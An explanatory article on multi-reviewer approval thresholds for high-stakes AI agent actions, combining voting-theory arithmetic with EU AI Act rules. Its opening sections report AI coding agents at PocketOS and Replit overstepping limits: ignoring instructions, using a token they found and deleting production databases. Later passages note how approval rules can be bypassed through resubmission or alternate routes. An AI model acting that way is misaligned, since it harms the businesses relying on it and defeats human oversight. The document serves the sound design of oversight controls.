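# When requiring several overseers to agree makes high-stakes AI actions safer

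## What a k-of-n approval rule is and the two errors it can make

A k-of-n approval rule lets an action go ahead only if at least k of n designated reviewers approve it. A reviewer is a person, an AI model or an automated check that votes to approve or refuse a proposed action, and k is the threshold. When k equals n, the rule is unanimity, and any single refusal stops the action. Such rules are much older than AI, and many companies require two signatures on a large payment. They matter for AI because language models now work as agents, programs that carry out a task by calling other software. An agent can run commands, change files and move money with no person at the computer. Whoever operates the agent can make it wait for a vote before any step that could do serious harm or can't be undone. Extra reviewers take time and attention, and it is far from obvious that they always improve safety.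 The question is when a vote among several reviewers prevents more harm than one good reviewer would.

### One deletion under three thresholds

In April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held both the live database and the backups. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the deletion took a single call and the outage lasted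 30 hours.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, but it ran one anyway. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*: the agent found an access token on the user's machine, and Railway's API carried out the deletion at once, as it would have for any script with a valid token. Railway later recovered the data.

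Suppose the call had instead gone to three reviewers: an engineer at PocketOS, a second AI model, and an automated check that looks up which databases a volume holds. The engineer is in a hurry and approves. The model sees only the agent's explanation, which describes the volume as test data, and also approves. The check finds the production database and refuses. With two approvals, the deletion goes ahead under a 1-of-3 or 2-of-3 rule, and only a 3-of-3 rule blocks it. If the model had also refused, a 2-of-3 rule would have been enough to block the deletion.

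| Approvals out of three | 1-of-3 | 2-of-3 | 3-of-3 (unanimity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stops | stops | stops |
| 1 | goes ahead | stops | stops |
| 2 | goes ahead | goes ahead | stops |
| 3 | goes ahead | goes ahead | goes ahead |

Letting this deletion through would be a wrongful approval, an error in which a harmful action goes ahead. Suppose instead that the volume really is an old test copy that costs the company money every month, and the automated check refuses the deletion because its records are out of date. Requiring unanimity would then cause a wrongful refusal, an error in which the rule blocks a safe and useful action.

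From left to right along any row of the table, an outcome can change from "goes ahead" to "stops" but never the other way. So if the votes stay the same, raising the threshold cannot create a wrongful approval or reverse a wrongful refusal. This is true however accurate the reviewers are, and whether or not they tend to make the same mistakes. But real reviewers may vote differently under different rules. The reviewers' error rates determine how much raising k by one reduces wrongful approvals and increases wrongful refusals, and the next section gives the arithmetic.

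None of this helps unless the vote stands between the agent's request and its execution. PocketOS's written instructions did not stand there, because they were only text for the model to read. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, place approval checkpoints in the "harness", the software around the model that turns its outputs into actions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue for authorising each action when the agent calls an outside tool, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. They apply an old computer security principle called complete mediation, which means checking every attempt at access at the point of use. The PocketOS case shows why every attempt needs checking. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but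 the agent used an older route that had no such delay, so a three-person vote on the dashboard's delete button would have made no difference.

### Starting, stopping and repairing

A high threshold is cautious only if doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing is safe in the deletion example, because a volume that nobody deletes today will still be there tomorrow, and keeping it takes up only a little storage.

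A few hours later, the same company's service is down, and an agent proposes to restore the database from an offsite copy. Every hour of delay now harms the car rental firms and their customers. Requiring unanimity has become risky, because under a 3-of-3 rule one sleeping reviewer can prolong the outage until morning. A low threshold isn't automatically right either, since a hasty restore could write old data over newer records. When both acting and waiting can do damage, choosing k requires comparing the harm from each.

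Lawmakers have faced the same difficulty. Under *Recital 35* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, police should in principle get approval from a judge or an independent authority before each use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places. The recital allows exceptions for urgent situations in which getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible".

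For an emergency stop, the proposed action is to halt the agent, so the cautious rule is 1-of-n, which lets any one reviewer halt it. This is equivalent to requiring unanimous approval to continue. Under a k-of-n rule for going ahead, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block, so if three reviewers must all agree to continue, any one of them can stop the agent. If a policy lists "shut down the agent" among the high-impact actions that need unanimous approval, a rule meant to restrain the agent ends up protecting it from its overseers. The high threshold makes sense again for restarting after a halt, because a restart allows the agent to resume acting.

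The AI Act takes this approach to stopping systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The text does not require them to get a second person's agreement first. But letting one person stop the system is cautious only if someone has designed a safe state for it to halt in. An agent halted halfway through moving records from one database to another may leave customers with half their data in each.

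Operators can sometimes let an action go ahead without approval and give people time to reverse it. Abdelwahab reports that since the PocketOS incident, Railway has also applied its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. The agent's call still succeeds without any approvals, but a person has two days to reverse it. If somebody notices in time, the delay makes a wrongful approval much less harmful, which may do more good than adding a second or third reviewer. Replit, another coding platform, made similar changes after its agent deleted production data in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that it automatically separated development and production databases, improved rollback, and introduced a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot touch live code.

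### Which actions need approval

A long task can involve far more steps than people could read, so current guidance calls for human approval of only certain kinds of action. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its governance framework for AI agents, asks for approval of high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions, and also when an agent's behaviour is unusual or crosses a boundary set by the user. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, has users confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires them to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks outright. Developers are also wary of asking too often, since people who see a stream of prompts start approving them by reflex. A common suggestion is to start with strict approval requirements and relax them as the agent builds a record of reliability.

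This guidance is mostly about when to bring in a human. It contains much less about how many to bring in or how many of them must agree.

EU law in effect sets k at 2 for one narrow use. Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, an organisation that uses a remote biometric identification system may not take any action or decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. AI reviewers do not count towards the two. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page defines these systems as ones that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data with a reference database. Face recognition on a street camera would be a typical case. Unlocking a phone with one's face is not covered, because the recital, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes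 one-to-one checks that only confirm a person's identity.

According to *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. To keep the burden light, the recital allows the two people to belong to the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Automatic log entries can be enough to record their separate checks. Two colleagues on the same shift, looking at the same pair of photographs on the same screen, would seem to satisfy the rule. The wording of the law does not settle whether the second person's check adds much.

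The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so this exception could exempt much of what the rule would otherwise cover.

As of December 2026, the requirement does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies Article 14 to biometric systems of this kind from 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

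### The running example

The same invented example is used throughout to compare rules. Three reviewers vote on each action an agent proposes, and 1% of proposed actions are harmful. Each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of the harmful actions and wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones. These figures leave open how often the reviewers are wrong about the same actions, which greatly affects how often a rule makes errors.

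The benchmark is one such reviewer working alone. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 are harmful and 9,900 are safe. The reviewer approves 10 of the harmful ones and refuses 990 of the safe ones. Although the reviewer is right nine times out of ten, 990 of the 1,080 refusals, or eleven in twelve, are mistakes, because harmful proposals are so rare. Anyone designing a rule that makes refusal easier has to account for these false alarms.

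"Safer" then needs a definition that counts both errors. Let H be the average harm from a wrongful approval and C the average cost of a wrongful refusal, including any harm that comes from not acting. If a rule approves a fraction *a* of harmful actions and refuses a fraction *r* of safe ones, its expected loss per proposal, compared with perfect decisions, is

0.01 × *a* × H + 0.99 × *r* × C.

The single reviewer's expected loss is 0.001H + 0.099C. A k-of-n rule is safer if its expected loss is lower. The formula leaves out the reviewers' time, which makes every panel look slightly better than it is.

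An approval rule that beats a single reviewer can still do worse than having no review or banning the action. With no review, the expected loss is 0.01H per proposal, so a single reviewer is an improvement only if H is more than 11 times C. For trivial actions, it is better to let the agent act without review. An operator could also forbid this type of action altogether and lose 0.99C per proposal, which is better than using the single reviewer once H is more than 891 times C.

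The PocketOS deletion may well belong at that far end, since a 30-hour outage could easily be thousands of times worse than keeping an unwanted volume for another day. If so, a reviewer who misses one harmful action in ten is not good enough to justify letting the agent delete production volumes. Abdelwahab concedes that the token the agent found gave more access than the work required. Giving the agent the power to delete those volumes would make sense only if a panel missed far fewer harmful actions than its members do individually.

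## Choosing the threshold when reviewers err independently

Three reviewers who each miss one harmful action in ten can miss far fewer as a panel, but only if they tend to miss different ones. The simplest assumption is that their errors are independent, which means that among harmful actions, and likewise among safe ones, one reviewer's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. Errors on real panels often aren't independent, because reviewers share training, tools and information. Independence is still the place to start, because it allows exact calculation of a panel's error rates and provides a benchmark for real panels.

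### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result about independent voters is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) list its premises in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*. There are two options, exactly one of which is correct, and both are equally likely to be correct at the outset. Each voter picks the correct one with the same probability p, independently of the others, and the group follows a simple majority. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half. With p at 0.8, thirteen voters are enough for the majority to be right more than 99% of the time.

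If one reviewer is right 90% of the time, adding two equally accurate reviewers and deciding by majority vote raises accuracy to 97.2%. The new reviewers change the outcome only when both disagree with the first. They correct a mistake of hers with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1%, and overturn a right answer with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%, for a net gain of 7.2 percentage points. If reviewers are wrong more often than right, adding two more lowers accuracy.

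The theorem applies only when the question has a correct answer, even if nobody on the panel knows it. Whether a storage volume holds a live database is such a question, but whether a known risk is worth taking may depend on values and have no correct answer for the majority to converge on.

Even where its premises hold, the theorem doesn't determine whether to require unanimity. A jury theorem, in the general form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, takes a voting procedure as given and describes how the group's performance depends on its size. Choosing k instead means varying the procedure while the panel stays the same size. Under unanimity, adding reviewers also makes a safe action less likely to be approved. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time, the chance that all of them approve it is 73% with three reviewers, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty.

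The other difficulty is that the theorem measures only accuracy, so approving an unsafe action counts the same as rejecting a safe one. By that measure, the best policy in the running example is to approve everything without looking, which is right 99% of the time because 99% of proposals are safe. A 2-of-3 rule is right 97.2% of the time, and a 3-of-3 rule 73.2%.

### Both errors at each threshold

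The two errors need separate formulas. Let *u* be the probability that one reviewer approves a harmful action, and *v* the probability that one reviewer refuses a safe action. A wrongful approval needs at least k approvals of a harmful action, so its probability is

*a* = the sum, for j from k to n, of (n choose j) × *u*ʲ × (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where "n choose j" is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n. A wrongful refusal happens when a safe action gets fewer than k approvals:

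*r* = the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of (n choose j) × (1 − *v*)ʲ × *v*ⁿ⁻ʲ

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses the same model to study committees that accept or reject business projects. In the running example, *u* and *v* are both 0.1. Under a 2-of-3 rule, exactly two reviewers can approve a harmful action in three ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, for a total of 2.7%. There is also a 0.1% chance that all three approve it, so a harmful action has a 2.8% chance of passing.

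| Rule | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal | Harmful actions approved, per 10,000 proposals | Safe actions refused, per 10,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 10 | 990 |
| 1-of-3 | 27.1% | 0.1% | 27.1 | 9.9 |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8 | 277.2 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.1 | 2,682.9 |

The 2-of-3 rule makes fewer than a third as many errors of each kind as the single reviewer, so it is safer however much harm each kind does. Whether the other two thresholds are safer depends on the relative harm of the two errors. Unanimity reduces wrongful approvals a hundredfold but blocks more than a quarter of all safe actions. It has a lower expected loss than a single reviewer only if H, the harm from a wrongful approval, is more than about 171 times C, the loss from a wrongful refusal, while a 1-of-3 rule does only if H is less than about 57 times C.

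### Deriving the best threshold

Choosing the best threshold requires working out how likely the action is to be safe, given the votes. Before anyone votes, the odds that it is safe are 99 to 1. A reviewer approves 90% of safe actions and 10% of harmful ones, so an approval is nine times as likely if the action is safe. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each approval multiplies the odds by 9 and each refusal divides them by 9. Because the reviewers err independently, the factors for several votes can be multiplied together.

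Suppose the odds that an action is safe are now 891 to 1. Refusing every action with these odds would lose C 891 times for each loss of H it prevented. Approving is therefore better when H is less than 891 times C. In general, the panel should approve whenever the odds of safety exceed H divided by C.

| Approvals out of three | Odds that the action is safe | Approve if H is less than |
|---|---|---|
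| 0 | about 0.14 to 1 | 0.14 × C |
| 1 | 11 to 1 | 11 × C |
| 2 | 891 to 1 | 891 × C |
| 3 | 72,171 to 1 | 72,171 × C |

The best rule is 2-of-3 if the harm from a wrongful approval (H) is between 11 and 891 times the harm from a wrongful refusal (C). Unanimity is best between 891 and 72,171 times. Above 72,171, even three approvals leave too much risk, and the operator should forbid the action or find better reviewers. Between 0.14 and 11, one approval is enough. In the rare case that H is less than 0.14 times C, the action should go ahead even if all three reviewers refuse it.

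The figure of 891 appeared earlier as the point beyond which a ban is better than a single reviewer. It recurs here because one approval and one refusal cancel out, so two approvals and a refusal are exactly as strong evidence as one approval. A panel can also give three approvals and no refusals, which makes it reasonable to permit actions up to 81 times as harmful.

If H is 10,000 times C for a deletion, as it might well have been for the PocketOS one, a single reviewer's expected loss is 10.1C per proposal, and a 2-of-3 vote reduces it to 2.8C. Both are worse than banning such deletions, which has an expected loss of 0.99C. Requiring all three reviewers to agree reduces the loss to 0.37C, so it is the only one of these review rules that makes it sensible to let the agent perform such deletions.

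These limits depend on numbers that operators seldom know well. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful instead of one in 100, the range of H/C in which unanimity is best moves up about tenfold, to between 8,991 and 728,271. Reviewers' accuracy matters more. If harmful actions are so well disguised that each reviewer approves 60% of them, an approval multiplies the odds that an action is harmless by only 1.5, and three approvals raise those odds from 99 to 1 to about 334 to 1. Unanimity would then let through 22% of harmful actions, while a 2-of-3 vote would let through 65%, more than a single reviewer would. Even 22% is far too high for a deletion where H is 10,000 times C.

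Economists have worked out the general case. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that when both answers are equally likely and both errors equally costly, the best rule is a weighted majority in which a voter who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). For a reviewer in the running example, that weight is log 9. Adding logarithms of odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds, so the weighted vote is equivalent to the calculation above. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, showed that unequal starting odds and unequal costs together change the number of votes required but not the weights. If all voters are equally accurate, the best rule is either a k-of-n rule or a decision that ignores the voters, as happens above 72,171.

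*The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) also allows voters to be better at recognising one kind of case than the other. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) restates that result and proves it from Bayes' rule. All of this work assumes that reviewers vote for what they concluded, but a reviewer who considers how the rule works may have reason to vote differently.

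### Unequal reviewers

In practice, some reviewers are more accurate than others, but a k-of-n rule counts every vote equally. If an expert who is right 99% of the time replaces one of the three reviewers, her approval multiplies the odds by 99, while approval from both of the others multiplies them by 81 (9 × 9). If H is about 100 times C, the best rule is to follow her vote alone. If H is 1,000 times C, the best rule is to require her approval and that of at least one colleague. No choice of k reproduces either rule. An operator with one excellent reviewer and two ordinary ones may do better to give the excellent one a veto than to add up votes.

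Reviewers can also lean towards caution. Suppose each of three reviewers approves only 1% of harmful actions but refuses 30% of safe ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that an action is safe by 70, while a refusal divides them by only 3.3. Two approvals and one refusal now leave odds of 147,000 to 1, so a 2-of-3 rule remains the best choice until H reaches 147,000 times C. An operator who trains reviewers to refuse when in doubt and also requires unanimity is adding the same caution twice, and with these reviewers would block about 66% of safe actions.

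A reviewer at the other extreme, who tosses a coin, gets a weight of zero under Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's formula, as does anyone who approves safe and harmful actions equally often. Yet adding a coin-tosser to a panel that requires unanimity would halve its wrongful approvals, which would look like a real safety improvement to an operator who counted only the harmful actions that got through. It would also block half of the safe actions that the panel used to approve.

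### Larger panels

When the two error rates are equal, as in the running example, the best decision depends only on the lead, which is the number of approvals minus the number of refusals. With an odd number of reviewers, an action needs a lead of three if H is between 891 and 72,171 times C. That takes a unanimous vote with three reviewers, at least four approvals with five, and at least five with seven.

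| Rule | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal | Expected loss if H is 10,000 times C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.37C |
| 4-of-5 | 0.046% | 8.1% | 0.13C |
| 5-of-7 | 0.018% | 2.6% | 0.04C |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41.0% | 0.41C |

Moving from 3-of-3 to 4-of-5 reduces both errors. Moving from 3-of-3 to 5-of-5 makes the expected loss slightly worse, because the extra wrongful refusals outweigh the few extra harmful actions it catches. This matches Sah and Stiglitz's general finding that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the requirement should rise by less than the number of members added. If the two error rates are equal, it should rise by one for every two new members. For a panel of seven like this one, unanimity would be the best rule only if H were more than about 5.8 million times C.

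The argument for unanimity in the running example depends partly on the panel being small. If an operator can find seven reviewers whose errors are independent, requiring a strong majority of them gives more protection than requiring three out of three, and blocks far fewer legitimate actions. But that independence is hard to achieve, and it gets harder with each reviewer added.

More reviewers also take more time, but Sah and Stiglitz point out that reviewing in sequence can save some of it. A unanimous panel can stop at the first refusal, which in the running example lowers the average from three reviews to about 2.7. A 2-of-3 panel can stop as soon as two reviewers agree and needs 2.2 reviews on average. However, if reviewers on a unanimous panel know that the first refusal ends the review, the second can infer that the first approved and may look less closely.

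### When one approval is enough: the unilateralist's curse

Under a 1-of-n rule, adding reviewers makes wrongful approvals more common, because a single mistaken approval is enough and each added reviewer might make one. A harmful action that would be approved 27% of the time with three reviewers would be approved 41% of the time with five and 65% with ten.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this as a problem for any group whose members can each act alone. One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. Austin thought a few could do little harm, but they became one of the country's worst agricultural pests.

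In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of N people estimates the value of an initiative and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, independent of the others' errors. If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Although nobody in the model is selfish or biased, the person with the highest estimate decides, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this, in a sense, the obverse of Condorcet's theorem, because the highest estimate moves further from the truth as the group grows, while the average estimate gets closer.

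The chance that somebody goes ahead also depends on how harmful the action is, which the running example leaves out. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, four people are enough to give about a 50% chance that somebody goes ahead. With the same four people, the chance falls to about 9% at a true value of −2 and about 0.5% at −3. The curse therefore mostly affects moderately bad actions, provided that worse actions also look worse. An AI agent's worse mistakes may not look worse. To a reviewer who sees only the agent's description of a "test volume", deleting the production database looks no worse than deleting a real test volume.

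Operators can end up with a 1-of-n rule for dangerous actions, even though few of them would choose one deliberately. If an agent may resubmit a refused request until some reviewer accepts it, one lenient reviewer is enough to get it approved. The same happens when an agent has several routes to the same action, as at PocketOS, because the most permissive route determines what the agent can do.

One remedy Bostrom and colleagues consider is for people to raise their own bar for acting when they know that others could also act. In one version of the model, the best policy is to act only if the estimated value is above 0.54 when there are two people, and above 1 when there are four. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that it is a mistake to think of the curse as a flaw affecting all agents, including rational ones. But to use this remedy, each person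 must work out how many others there are and how they will reason. A majority vote requires much less of people, and in a simulated group of five it did nearly as well as knowing the true value.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. Where any one member can block an initiative, the most pessimistic person decides, and good initiatives fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A unanimous approval panel has the same weakness, which is why a 3-of-3 rule refuses 27.1% of safe actions. Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US government history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that such successes may be easier to remember than failures,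 and that the curse would still be real even if acting alone had done more good than harm on balance. The objection is weaker against an approval rule, since an agent that is refused can usually ask again with better evidence.

### Reading a split vote

Reliable reviewers may often disagree, so a split doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong with the action or the reviewers. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated how often this happens with independent advisers who are all equally likely to be right. They count a panel as visibly split when at least two advisers are on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but the panel is visibly split in about 61%.

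As a panel grows, the probability of a correct majority and the probability of a visible split both approach 100%, and each adviser's accuracy, p, determines which does so faster. For a panel of n advisers, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like pⁿ, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))ⁿ. The values p and 2√(p(1 − p)) are equal when p = 4(1 − p), which gives p = 4/5. If p is at least 4/5, a correct majority is always more likely than a split, but if p is lower, a split eventually becomes more likely. This first happens with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, or with six who are each right 60% of the time.

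A majority vote becomes more accurate as reviewers are added on either side of the 4/5 boundary, and a split panel can still be right. The boundary is therefore neither a safety limit nor a point at which to stop adding reviewers. In a large panel, however, treating any dissent as a reason to stop would block most safe actions. If 20 good reviewers vote on a safe action, at least one will refuse it 88% of the time.

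By this definition a panel of three can never be visibly split, because it has too few members for two on each side. If any disagreement counts, the three reviewers in the running example disagree on 27% of proposals, or 2,700 out of 10,000. Of these, 27 are harmful, which is 1%, the same share as among all proposals. With equal error rates, knowing only that the reviewers disagreed therefore doesn't help predict whether the action is safe, but the vote count does. The odds that the action is safe are 891 to 1 after two approvals and one refusal, and 11 to 1 after one approval and two refusals.

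The margin matters for the same reason. Sasahara and colleagues consider 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. The majority is right in 93.8% of cases overall, but in only 84.5% when the vote is 8 to 6, because six votes on each side cancel and leave two. A log that records only "approved" loses this information. An operator could record the count and, for example, delay actions that only just reached the threshold so that someone can still reverse them.

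A vote count also leaves out the reviewers' reasons. In the arithmetic above, every refusal divides the odds by 9. A refusal backed by a record showing the live database on the volume should divide them by far more, and two approvals from reviewers who never saw the record shouldn't outweigh it. When a minority answer identifies a potentially serious risk, Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping the warning visible even if the system presents a single combined answer. An approval panel could do this by showing the other reviewers the reason for a refusal and voting again before a 2-of-3 majority can approve the action.

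Too little disagreement can also be a warning. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a real panel splits with how often independent reviewers of the same accuracy would. If three reviewers who are each right 90% of the time disagree on 5% of proposals instead of 27%, the proposals may be a mixture of very easy and very hard cases. The reviewers may also be making the same mistakes, in which case the odds that their unanimous approval is correct are much lower than 72,171 to 1.

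## What correlated errors do to each threshold

In the running example, requiring three approvals instead of two cut wrongful approvals 28-fold. If the reviewers have even a modest tendency to miss the same harmful actions, most of that benefit disappears.

### Agreement and correlated errors

Good reviewers agree with each other mostly because they are right. Two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, vote the same way on 82% of proposals. If half the proposals in a test set are harmful, the correlation between their votes is 0.64, even though their errors are uncorrelated.

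An operator therefore has to measure correlation given the truth. Among harmful actions alone, let *u* be the chance that one reviewer approves and *b* the chance that two particular reviewers both do. The correlation between their errors is

ρ = (*b* − *u*²) / (*u* × (1 − *u*))

The correlation between two reviewers' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always make the same mistakes. It should be calculated separately for safe and unsafe actions because it may differ between them. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an extreme case in which each AI judge individually does no better than a coin toss, but the judges tend to vote the same way as each other on one kind of item and not on the other. A method that assumes the votes are independent given the truth can't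 use them to tell the two kinds apart, but with enough judges, a method that accounts for how strongly they agree can do so almost perfectly.

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think votes are independent whenever voters don't influence each other. Shared evidence, shared methods or even a hot room can lead several people to the same error. Suppose one harmful action in ten is so well disguised that each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of approving it, while each has a 4.4% chance of approving any other harmful action. Each reviewer still approves 10% of harmful actions overall, but all three approve 2.2% of them, about 22 times the rate for independent errors.

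Among disguised actions alone, these reviewers err independently, but each is wrong more often than right, so Condorcet's other main premise, competence, fails. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Accounting for every common cause makes independence plausible but almost always reveals some situations in which the voters are unreliable.

### A model with one shared judgment

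In the simplest model of correlated errors, all the reviewers share one judgment with probability *s*, and that judgment is wrong as often as a single reviewer's. The rest of the time they err independently. The chance that a unanimous panel of n approves a harmful action is then

*a* = *s* × *u* + (1 − *s*) × *u*ⁿ

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, so the rate never falls below *s* × *u*. The correlation ρ between any two reviewers' errors equals *s*. Engineers use a similar model for backup components that fail together.

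If *s* is 0.2 for both harmful and safe actions, the running example changes as follows.

| Rule | Wrongful approval, independent | Wrongful approval, *s* = 0.2 | Wrongful refusal, independent | Wrongful refusal, *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 27.1% | 23.7% | 0.1% | 2.08% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 4.24% | 2.8% | 4.24% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 2.08% | 27.1% | 23.7% |

A 2-of-3 vote still makes fewer than half as many errors of each kind as a single reviewer. But requiring the third approval now only halves wrongful approvals and still blocks almost 24% of safe actions. That share is slightly lower than before because some of the reviewers' mistaken refusals now fall on the same actions.

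After three approvals, the odds that the action is safe are now about 3,630 to 1 instead of 72,171 to 1. The odds after a split vote don't change, because in this model a split can only happen when the reviewers judged separately. A 2-of-3 rule therefore remains best when the harm from a wrongful approval, H, is between 11 and 891 times the loss from a wrongful refusal, C. Unanimity is now best only when H is between 891 and about 3,630 times C.

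This reverses the earlier conclusion about deletions for which H is 10,000 times C. With *s* at 0.2, the expected loss under unanimity rises from 0.37C per proposal to 2.31C. The expected loss under a ban is only 0.99C, so the operator should forbid such deletions. Adding reviewers can't change that, because wrongly approving 2% of harmful actions adds 2C to the expected loss by itself. A 3-of-3 rule is better than a ban only if *s* is below about 0.064.

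Larger panels can still reduce false alarms. A 5-of-7 rule also lets through about 2% of harmful actions, but it refuses only 4.1% of safe ones.

### The effective number of votes

A common way to summarise correlation is to ask how many independent reviewers would carry as much information as the actual panel. If one vote has variance σ², the average of n votes with correlation ρ has variance (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance is the effective number of votes:

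n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.2, three reviewers are worth about 2.1 independent votes and nine are worth about 3.5, and no panel can be worth more than 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found similar limits for sources that give numerical estimates, and called them "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the formula to AI judges and finds that nine of them are worth two effective votes.

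The formula measures the precision of an average, while a unanimity rule depends on how often every reviewer is wrong at once. If nine reviewers were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, all nine would approve about 0.03% of harmful actions. In the shared-judgment model, all nine approve 2%, almost 60 times as many.

### Same correlation, different joint failures

If each reviewer approves 10% of harmful actions and the correlation between any two reviewers' approvals is 0.2, any two reviewers both approve 2.8% of them. These figures don't determine how often the third reviewer also approves those actions. If the third always does, 2-of-3 and 3-of-3 rules both let through 2.8% of harmful actions. If the third never does, a 3-of-3 rule lets through none, while a 2-of-3 rule lets through 8.4%, close to the 10% that a single reviewer would approve.

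In the first of these cases, the 2-of-3 rule performs exactly as well as it would with independent reviewers. Kaniovski (2009), in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes*, proved that for a jury of any size, votes can be correlated in ways that leave the majority's accuracy unchanged. An operator who tested only the majority vote would see no effect from the correlation, even though unanimity would let through 28 times as many harmful actions as with independent errors.

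More realistic models fall between these extremes. One is the beta-binomial model, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with 4 red balls, which stand for errors, and 36 white ones. Each reviewer draws a ball, then returns it with ten more of the same colour. The chance of an error is 4 in 40 for the first reviewer, 14 in 50 for the second if the first was wrong, and 24 in 60 for the third if both were wrong. Multiplying these gives a 1.12% chance that all three are wrong.

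In another model, each reviewer separately decides whether to follow an opinion leader, who does not vote. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is as accurate as the reviewers, the correlation between reviewers' votes is the square of the probability that a reviewer follows the leader. A correlation of 0.2 therefore means that each reviewer follows the leader about 45% of the time. The model in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) includes correlations between pairs of voters but sets any further correlation among three or more to zero.

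All four models in this table have the same individual error rate, 10%, and the same correlation, 0.2.

| Model | 2-of-3 wrongful approval | 3-of-3 wrongful approval | Nine reviewers all approve a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared judgment | 4.24% | 2.08% | 2.0% |
| Opinion leader | 5.83% | 1.28% | 0.02% |
| Beta-binomial | 6.16% | 1.12% | 0.05% |
| Pairwise correlation only | 7.12% | 0.64% | 0.000007% |

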